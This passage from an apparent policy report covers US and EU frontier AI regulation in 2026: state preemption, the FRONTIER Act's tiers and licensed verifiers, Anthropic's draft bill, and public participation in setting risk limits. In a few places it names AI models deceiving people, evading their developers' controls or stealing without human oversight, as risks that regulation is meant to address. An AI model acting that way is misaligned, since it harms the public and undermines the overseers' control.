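The two coalitions also disagree about preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. a16z wants Congress to regulate model development and the states to police harmful uses. That would seem to leave room for Colorado's rules on notice and human review, though not necessarily for its rules on developers' documents. The firm also believes the Constitution limits state laws that burden businesses elsewhere. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that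 courts must weigh those burdens against a law's benefits but almost never have the data to do it well.

The Trump administration has also attacked state laws that regulate how AI is used. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". The Justice Department then sided with xAI against Colorado's 2024 act. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

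The technology industry's main argument for one national standard is the cost of complying with many different ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion by 2035, as Broadband Breakfast reported. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions about adoption and productivity. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it would further fragment AI regulation, but he signed it.

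Politicians haven't divided neatly by party. Polis, a Democrat, supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, using the same 10^26 threshold as California. The Trump White House called his bill "unfixable", and it failed in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

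In June 2026, a draft bill in the House of Representatives proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state legislators objected to the override itself, predicting that technology companies would use it in court against other state measures. State laws on the use of AI might not be safe from the override if judges read "development" broadly.

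The November elections strengthened the opponents of a broad override. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Representative Lori Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed the June draft, so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

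Keith reported that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said at a panel in Washington on 1 December that Congress should match the strongest state protections nationally. Fiefia wanted the states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". Trahan's proposal would not guarantee one, because companies would still face different rules in any state that went further than Congress.

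## Affected communities and impact assessment in decisions about frontier risk

The dispute over preemption is about which government makes the rules, but the people AI affects may have little say under any government. The applicant in the earlier example did not choose the software that ranked her, and the victims of a nerve-agent attack would have had no part in the decision to release the model that helped the attacker. Some critics of frontier AI rules therefore care as much about who takes part in decisions about risk as about what the rules target.

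### Being informed, being consulted and having power

An affected community is a group of people who bear a system's consequences, whether or not they use it. Its members could take part in at least four decisions, with much more influence over some than others.

| Decision | Being informed | Being consulted | Having power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | The developer publishes the list of dangers it tests for | It asks unions or disability groups what the list leaves out | A public body can add a harm to the list |
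| How much risk is acceptable | The developer publishes its thresholds | A regulator invites comments on a proposed limit | A legislature, or a regulator that answers to it, sets the limit |
| Whether to release a model | The developer publishes test results | It shows the results to an outside panel first | A regulator or panel can block the release |
| How to obtain redress | The employer tells an applicant that software ranked her | It hears her complaint | A court or independent reviewer can overturn the decision or award damages |

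The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, but give affected communities no power to stop a release. Colorado's 2026 law does more for rejected applicants, who can ask for human review and sue over unlawful discrimination.

Redress also depends on somebody recording what went wrong. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

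Communities can have power over a decision without each having a veto. Patients waiting for a new drug and people who fear a biological attack both have a stake in a model that is good at virology, and they may want opposite decisions about it. Somebody has to weigh their interests, and in a democracy that is usually a legislature or a regulator.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scale of participation, with four modes. In consultation, the project team collects participants' preferences. In inclusion, participants discuss particular design choices. In collaboration, they help create the options, and in ownership they shape the whole process. The scale also separates who takes part from what is at stake. For example, a company could recruit a representative sample of the public but ask them only about its chatbot's tone.

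### What Article 27 asks of deployers

An impact assessment is a written examination of whom a system may harm and how. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a fundamental-rights impact assessment once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, will have to complete one before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. The requirement will also cover any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

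The Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so a city council would have to do the assessment before using it, but a private supermarket chain would not.

The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups whom this use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of information from the system's provider
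- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

Suppose the council wants to use software to rank applicants for care home jobs. It might write that it will use the software every month for two years, and that the people affected include women returning from maternity leave and migrants with foreign qualifications. The risks would include low scores for career breaks and for certificates the software doesn't recognise. The council could have a recruiter read every application the software ranks in the bottom half. It could also promise to suspend the software if complaints show a pattern.

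The council then sends its results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template from the EU's AI Office. It must update the assessment if the facts change. But Article 27 doesn't make the council wait for approval, and it doesn't set a level of risk at which the council must give up the plan.

The article also does not require the council to speak to any care workers, so the council could complete all six parts without doing so. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could, where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

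Deployers must carry out the impact assessment because they know how the model will be used. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that a council will use it to hire care workers, how often, or who will read the rejected applications, so it could complete almost none of the assessment. But deployers depend on providers for information about the model itself, a weakness the AI Now Institute pointed out when the EU was drafting the AI Act. If the model marks down applicants for a career break, the council has to rely on the provider to explain why.

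### What developers must ask outsiders

The Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to give the AI Office a safety framework. All signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

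The code lists community consultations as one of several ways to gather information about a risk. A developer may use literature reviews or expert interviews instead. The code also leaves each developer to define and justify the level of systemic risk it will accept.

Most developers' own frameworks provide for even less outside input. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Almost every company scored zero on whether it sought outside guidance, including from the public, on how much risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent, for mentioning research and information shared through industry forums.

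None of the 12 described a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate or expressed that tolerance as a combination of likelihood and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept, so readers have no stated limit to challenge as too loose.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, but a company may consult people without promising to in writing. Some companies have also changed their frameworks since. The scores involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. But a score of zero on consultation required less judgement than most, because it means the framework contained nothing on consultation to assess.

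### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented attempt to let the public shape a language model is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The experiment built on Anthropic's method of training a model to judge and revise its own answers using a "constitution", a written list of principles, but members of the public wrote the list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that outsiders can read and debate such a list far more easily than they can examine thousands of individual choices by paid raters.

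For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

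Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible.

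The researchers didn't simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants by their votes into two groups with different opinions, and each statement received a consensus score:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B agree with a statement. If group A has two-thirds of the participants, about 77 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The statement would fail because the cut-off was about 0.72. A statement supported by 86 per cent of group A and 85 per cent of group B would just pass, at 0.73. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

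*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects each of the two groups from the other, but it does much less for a small community inside one of them. If 20 people in a group of 700 have a disability that a statement ignores, all 20 voting against it would lower their group's agreement by less than three percentage points.

Suresh and colleagues object that the method favours statements that nearly everyone accepts and drops contested ones, where it matters most who decides. For example, it drops statements about whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first.

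### What the trials changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own. The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and the two scored equally well on language and math tests and on ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing.

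These results show that public input didn't make the model worse, but they are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the public constitution experiment to its own constitution, on respect for the rights of people with disabilities. This changed a widely used product, but it was only one of 95 ideas, and Anthropic chose which one to take.

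The researchers removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so and changing its constitution would not give it one. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk, but had no vote on whether Anthropic should connect it to other systems, sell it or release it.

OpenAI took a more open-ended approach in 2023, when it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in what it called "Democratic Inputs to AI". According to Suresh and colleagues, the funded teams tried online voting, discussions in chat rooms, and focus groups or interviews, and some used language models to lead discussions or summarise views. The grants produced methods of consultation more than decisions, and many of the projects Suresh and colleagues reviewed gave no explicit guidance on how to use the results.

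In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey more directly connected to its products, in which more than 1,000 people around the world judged possible answers to contested questions. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then revised some passages and declined to adopt other suggestions. The Collective Intelligence Project, meanwhile, began its "Global Dialogues", which repeatedly ask about 1,000 people in dozens of countries what they want from AI, though no developer has to act on the answers.

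Suresh and colleagues place this kind of public rule-writing between consultation and inclusion on the four-mode scale. Its aim and choice of participants count as inclusion, but people give their views during a short period, the developer decides what to do with them, and it is hard to trace how a vote affected the finished model. Participants in these trials could influence a chatbot's manners and values, but not how much catastrophic risk a company may impose on everyone else.

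### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that technologists have taken that last decision for themselves. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, their April 2025 paper, compares frontier AI with the early nuclear industry. It relies on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis.

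No technology is perfectly safe, so somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Engineers can estimate how many people a reactor is likely to kill, but how many deaths the electricity is worth depends on what people value. Starr compared one person losing a year to injury with 365 people each losing a day. The total is the same, but many people think the first is worse. A society that counts only totals will set different limits from one that gives extra weight to how much each individual loses.

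Starr concluded that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should set the limit. He regarded experts who do both as a mark of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that experts now do both for AI. Public bodies have set no limits, so companies and AI safety organisations have written their own frameworks, which promise to avoid "catastrophe" without saying what would count as one or how likely it may be. Khlaaf and Myers West add that developers use an arms race with China to justify lower standards, although the nuclear limits date from a real arms race with the Soviet Union.

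One proposal would create new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and judges to set limits through democratic deliberation. These bodies would have to say how many deaths are tolerable and whom the limits protect.

The paper is mainly about military and national-security uses, such as software that recommends targets, and its evidence is strongest there. But its central claim also fits the commercial frameworks, and people on the other side of the debate largely accept it. Koessler and colleagues, who work at a research centre that favours compute and capability thresholds, write that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they develop or release a model, though they too think regulators are the most legitimate decision-makers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says the matter cannot be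 left to industry alone, and cites a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts thought third parties should set such thresholds. Those third parties could be other experts, so this is not quite support for public deliberation.

The two camps differ more over what to do until a public body acts. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on limits can take years or decades, and developers release new models every few months. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start setting explicit risk thresholds now, while regulators work out their own. Khlaaf and Myers West think this risks making the companies' numbers the starting point for everyone else. But without stated limits, companies still make the decision, and it is harder for outsiders to see what the companies decided.

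The nuclear precedent is also less democratic than the argument suggests. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of a limit from that period of one death a year for every 10,000 people, or 100 deaths a year in a city of a million. Starr, an engineer, recommended it. An engineer can propose a limit without usurping anyone's authority, as long as a public body can reject it. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on its safety goals, and Koessler and colleagues cite this consultation as a way to involve the public in setting risk thresholds.

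Public decisions aren't necessarily cautious. A legislature worried about falling behind China might accept more risk than some companies would, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves criticise the US military for adopting AI too fast. Their argument is therefore about who has the right to decide, and it doesn't guarantee a safer decision.

### A model for everyone has no obvious community

The most serious practical objection to participation is that the developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance which affected groups will matter most. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard from the engineering body IEEE that asks designers to list everyone a system affects. For self-driving cars, the long list includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, but a city could still invite all of them to a meeting. A language model may affect schoolchildren, programmers,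 novelists, patients and people who have never heard of it.

Suresh and colleagues accept the objection and make it part of their own argument. They say that trying to shape a universal model directly runs into a "participatory ceiling". One reason is that the companies that own the models answer to shareholders and have little legal liability for what others do with their products, so they gain little by sharing control. The other is that people know most about their own surroundings. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but she has much less to go on when asked in a survey whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey its intentions clearly.

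They would therefore move most participation closer to where models are used. Their plan has three layers, named after terms from construction. The foundation is the general model. The "subfloor" is a set of shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care, run by non-profits, unions, local governments or advocacy groups. The "surface" is a particular product in a particular place.

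One of their examples is software that listens to a doctor and patient and writes up the visit. It may misunderstand some dialects, and a single clinic has too few patients to find out which. In the subfloor, patients' organisations from several communities would pool recordings and decide which errors to look for. An organisation in a mostly Black community might concentrate on maternal health, and one for Asian-American immigrants on mental health. They could use the recordings to adapt a shared model and test it regularly. Each hospital's patients and staff would then decide whether they wanted the software, and any patient could refuse to have it in the room.

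A subfloor can also put pressure on the developer. A single journalist can't stop a company from training on her articles, but a union could negotiate for thousands of writers at once and demand payment or the removal of their work from the training data.

These cases are hypothetical, although the researchers based them on real organisations and discussed them with experts in each field. They also raise a problem of responsibility, because if a hospital's software harms a patient, the hospital, the patients' organisations and the developer might blame one another. Suresh and colleagues say scholars have not yet resolved how to divide the liability.

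Impact assessment by affected communities suits hiring software better than weapons risks. Applicants, unions and disability groups have an obvious interest in how software ranks candidates, and they could test it together. Nobody can identify such a community before a nerve-agent attack, because the attacker chooses the victims. Everybody is at risk, so a legislature is the natural body to represent them, or perhaps a citizens' assembly chosen by lot.

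Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit which effects a developer's risk threshold covers, in response to the objection that a developer can't foresee every use. The threshold would apply mainly where a single event could do large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could be held accountable. A chemical attack would usually meet both conditions, while a biased ranking would usually meet neither. A general limit can also be combined with extra protection for particular groups, as in the US, where oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for risks to schools, hospitals and prisons.

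### Secret tests

A public panel can't examine everything. A detailed account of how a model helped testers with a nerve agent could help an attacker, and so could a working attack on unpatched software. Governments also often classify their intelligence on possible attackers.

This is a good reason to keep test questions and answers secret, but not to exclude the public from deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under Starr's division of labour, a citizens' assembly could set a limit on how much any company may raise the yearly chance of a mass poisoning, without seeing a recipe for the poison. Vetted experts would then estimate whether a model stayed within that limit.

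It is harder to involve the public in deciding whether to release a particular model, because that decision means applying the risk limit to secret evidence. The risk estimates are also so uncertain that the experts' judgement may determine the decision. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving a few community representatives security clearance, or by publishing how far the experts disagreed and what they assumed. Khlaaf and Myers West worry about secrecy from both companies, which conceal how they build models, and armed forces, which conceal how they use them. Only some of what a company keeps confidential would help an attacker, and the rest protects its business.

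### Consultation that changes nothing

Critics who favour participation are often the most suspicious of it. A company can hold a workshop and then carry on as before, which researchers call "participation-washing". Ziosi and colleagues report a related worry about "pluralism washing", in which developers offer technical ways of balancing many people's values without changing how power is distributed. Suresh and colleagues admit that powerful companies could also co-opt the subfloors they propose.

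Participation also takes time, often from people who have little to spare. Asking a disability group to comment on every new model could use up its staff's time without protecting any of its members. Suresh and colleagues mention an exploratory project called UbuntuAI, in which African artists help build a collection of their work that AI companies could license. The artists would be paid and could gain control of the data, which would let them withhold it from a company that ignored them.

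Even weak consultation can help identify which harms count. People who live with a harm may notice it before an engineer does, and Anthropic's disability principle came from an exercise in which participants had no power. Weak consultation has much less effect on decisions about release, because the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and has a strong incentive to find objections unpersuasive. For consultation to influence those decisions, a developer or regulator would have to promise beforehand what it will do if participants oppose the release, such as delay it or publish its reasons for going ahead.

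## The proposal to regulate the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier risk cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. A developer's managers decide whether to consult outsiders before a release, how much to spend on security and whether to heed their own safety staff. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

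The proposal concerns only the severe risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not consider how to regulate software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces. They stress that the severe risks are still very uncertain, and think the main purpose of regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce that uncertainty. They therefore want a trigger that works before anyone knows which models are dangerous.

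### Objections to the alternatives

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to danger, and they expect it to become harder to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with compute below the threshold. States could disagree about whether the new model is covered, even if they all set the same threshold.

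Rules triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers another reason not to look for those abilities, even though the public relies mostly on developers to find out what their models can do.

Rules on use come too late for dangers that arise in training, such as a model that learns to deceive people. An employer or hospital using the model could hardly detect the deception and might be its victim. Legislators would also have to foresee how the technology will be used, and people keep finding new uses for it.

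Ball and Ramakrishnan add that use-based laws can burden far more businesses than rules for developers. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that makes decisions with a material effect on access to jobs and services. They argue that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A narrower definition of a decision would exclude this case, but legislators would still have to anticipate how AI will be used.

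### What a spending trigger would reach

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could choose another figure, or count only spending on computing power. They think a spending threshold would need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the methods those companies use. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

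Proponents of regulating the company compare AI developers to banks. A drug company can't usually make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators can examine drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer likewise keeps changing its models and safeguards after release.

Some of the risks they describe would not show up in any test of a model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to oversee them. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend partly on the developer's traders and other software.

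Two models can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model with some. A rule for the company could require it to consider what the two models could do together.

Regulating the company also avoids defining a "new" model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust old ones. The developer could instead report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities found in anything it is training, storing or offering to customers, and report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, mentioning a range from disclosure to constant inspection, as in nuclear power.

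A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, combines a compute threshold with tests of company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested this kind of hybrid as a possible intermediate step.

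| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later training | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report on risks from internal use, by default every three months; register with the Commerce Department |
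| Very large frontier developer | The same, but with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The financial tests also cover a company's affiliates. Spending $1 billion over 36 months averages about $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample.

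Three hypothetical companies show how the tests work. The first is a research start-up that has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It has spent $2.5 billion in 36 months, including $1.2 billion last year, but has earned only $20 million, so it fails the revenue test and stays in the lowest tier. If it keeps the model for its own use, it must report critical incidents but doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send the government regular reports on internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, which has no revenue test, would cover this company.

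The second company sells a coding assistant built on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has earned $900 million and spent $4 billion over the same period, so it is a large frontier developer. California's heavier duties begin above $500 million a year, so they wouldn't apply if the company earned a steady $300 million a year.

The third is a cloud company that has a model trained with 10^27 operations, earns $300 billion in revenue and spends $60 billion on AI. It is in the top tier and must hire a verifier.

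A fourth company that spent $20 billion without training any model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill. The bill applies the compute test first, so it keeps the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan most wanted to avoid.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that tying coverage to large AI investments would spare start-ups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). Only the two higher tiers have such a spending test, although few start-ups could afford a training run large enough to fall under the lowest tier.

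### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Verifiers would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers, who could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. They would report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as released models.

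This partly answers the complaint that developers grade their own models, but the developer still chooses its verifier, and a verifier may not want to lose a customer. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules. The government could also order extra assessments, and revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

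Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. The bill gives no number for either, so a private organisation would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a mass poisoning. Chauncey Starr wanted elected representatives and regulators to make such judgements about acceptable risk.

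Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill because competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for a new law. It also wanted the government to have ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. As introduced, the bill requires a developer to say how it will respond to a verifier's recommendations, but doesn't itself require it to follow them.

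A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's training, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The powers would apply to developers in every tier, including the research start-up. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

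A financial threshold doesn't automatically cover a company's internal use of AI. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. But it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore might not have covered July's break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The FRONTIER Act counts loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident whether or not the developer has released the model.

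### What the states would lose

The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies. They could also enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

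Colorado's right to human review after an automated rejection would therefore survive. Its rule that developers give employers documents about their software would probably survive too, since those documents don't concern catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would shield more developers from state rules than it would regulate federally. Its federal duties would apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its ban on state rules would protect anyone who builds an AI model. When California passed SB 53, its legislators said that smaller companies' models might one day need another law. The Act would prevent the state from requiring those companies to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks, even though no federal rule would cover them.

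### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly pitching its own draft to members of Congress. According to Reuters, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers would also have to test their models, disclose the results and pay for independent evaluations. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue the order and the company could challenge it afterwards.

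Mother Jones objected that the government couldn't act against a model likely to kill only a few people, and that the draft left out other harms, such as fraud. Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June.

The criticism of the figures applies equally to the FRONTIER Act and SB 53, which use the same figures. The FRONTIER Act does cover more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons and theft by a model acting without human oversight. That theft can include fraud, but a single incident must cause a loss of more than $1 billion. If a model tricked 300,000 people out of $5,000 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a court might treat the frauds as separate incidents.

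Suspending a model would disrupt everyone who relies on it, which is a reasonable argument for reserving that power for extreme dangers. But it doesn't justify having no power to order smaller corrections for lesser dangers. The figures also leave out probability. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths means 100 expected deaths, but neither bill specifies whether that chance is high enough to act on.

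### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft so broad that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its sponsors split the draft into separate bills and sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

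The bill had drawn some support from outside Congress. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy called it a "positive step", according to the L.A. Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The columnist thought the bill was stronger than any earlier federal proposal.

Trahan's rewrite of the bill would preserve stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reported that it would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom had asked for. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, and Broadband Breakfast noted that it was unclear who would decide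 whether a state law was "more protective".

Other members wanted different laws. Representative Ted Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch bill, was also drafting a bill on testing and audits. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed much stricter company regulation, under which AI companies would need federal charters, renewed every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both.

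All these proposals came from House members and would also have to pass the Senate. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before the new session opens on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, too few to end a filibuster or override a veto on their own. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring saw bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models, but thought divided government made their scope and timing uncertain.

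### How far this answers the critics

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with much of the criticism of model tests. They write that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model, and that the leading developers will control the most widely used of these for the foreseeable future. Their approach covers managers, staff and security practices, which a test of a model alone does not. Selbst and colleagues similarly advise including at least one social element along with the technology.

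But the people the proposal brings under scrutiny all work for the developer. A verifier would not visit the employer whose recruiters approve every ranking without reading it, and the rejected applicant would gain nothing from the FRONTIER Act. Members of the public could report critical incidents in confidence, but the Under Secretary would be required to review only developers' reports, not theirs. They could also comment on draft regulations, but neither right would let an affected community stop a release.

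This narrow focus comes from the bill's definition of harm. Congress could require the same companies to test their models for hiring bias, and the spending test would work just as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan chose to concentrate on frontier risks. The company trigger therefore addresses the objection that regulators look at models in isolation, but it does not settle the dispute over which harms deserve attention.

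### Small developers, stolen models and open weights

A rule that covers only large companies can't control a small company with a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the law's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the government couldn't extend it to a small firm that had trained a weapons-capable model with 4 × 10^25 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no "very good answer" to this problem. If only a few smaller firms had such models, a second company rule might cover them. If many people had them, governments might consider strict limits on owning and using powerful models, but these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want.

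A company rule can help prevent theft. The bill would require large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, and all frontier developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours. Its list of reportable incidents doesn't mention stolen training methods, though these were among Ball and Ramakrishnan's main worries. Once a thief has the weights, an emergency order can do little, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

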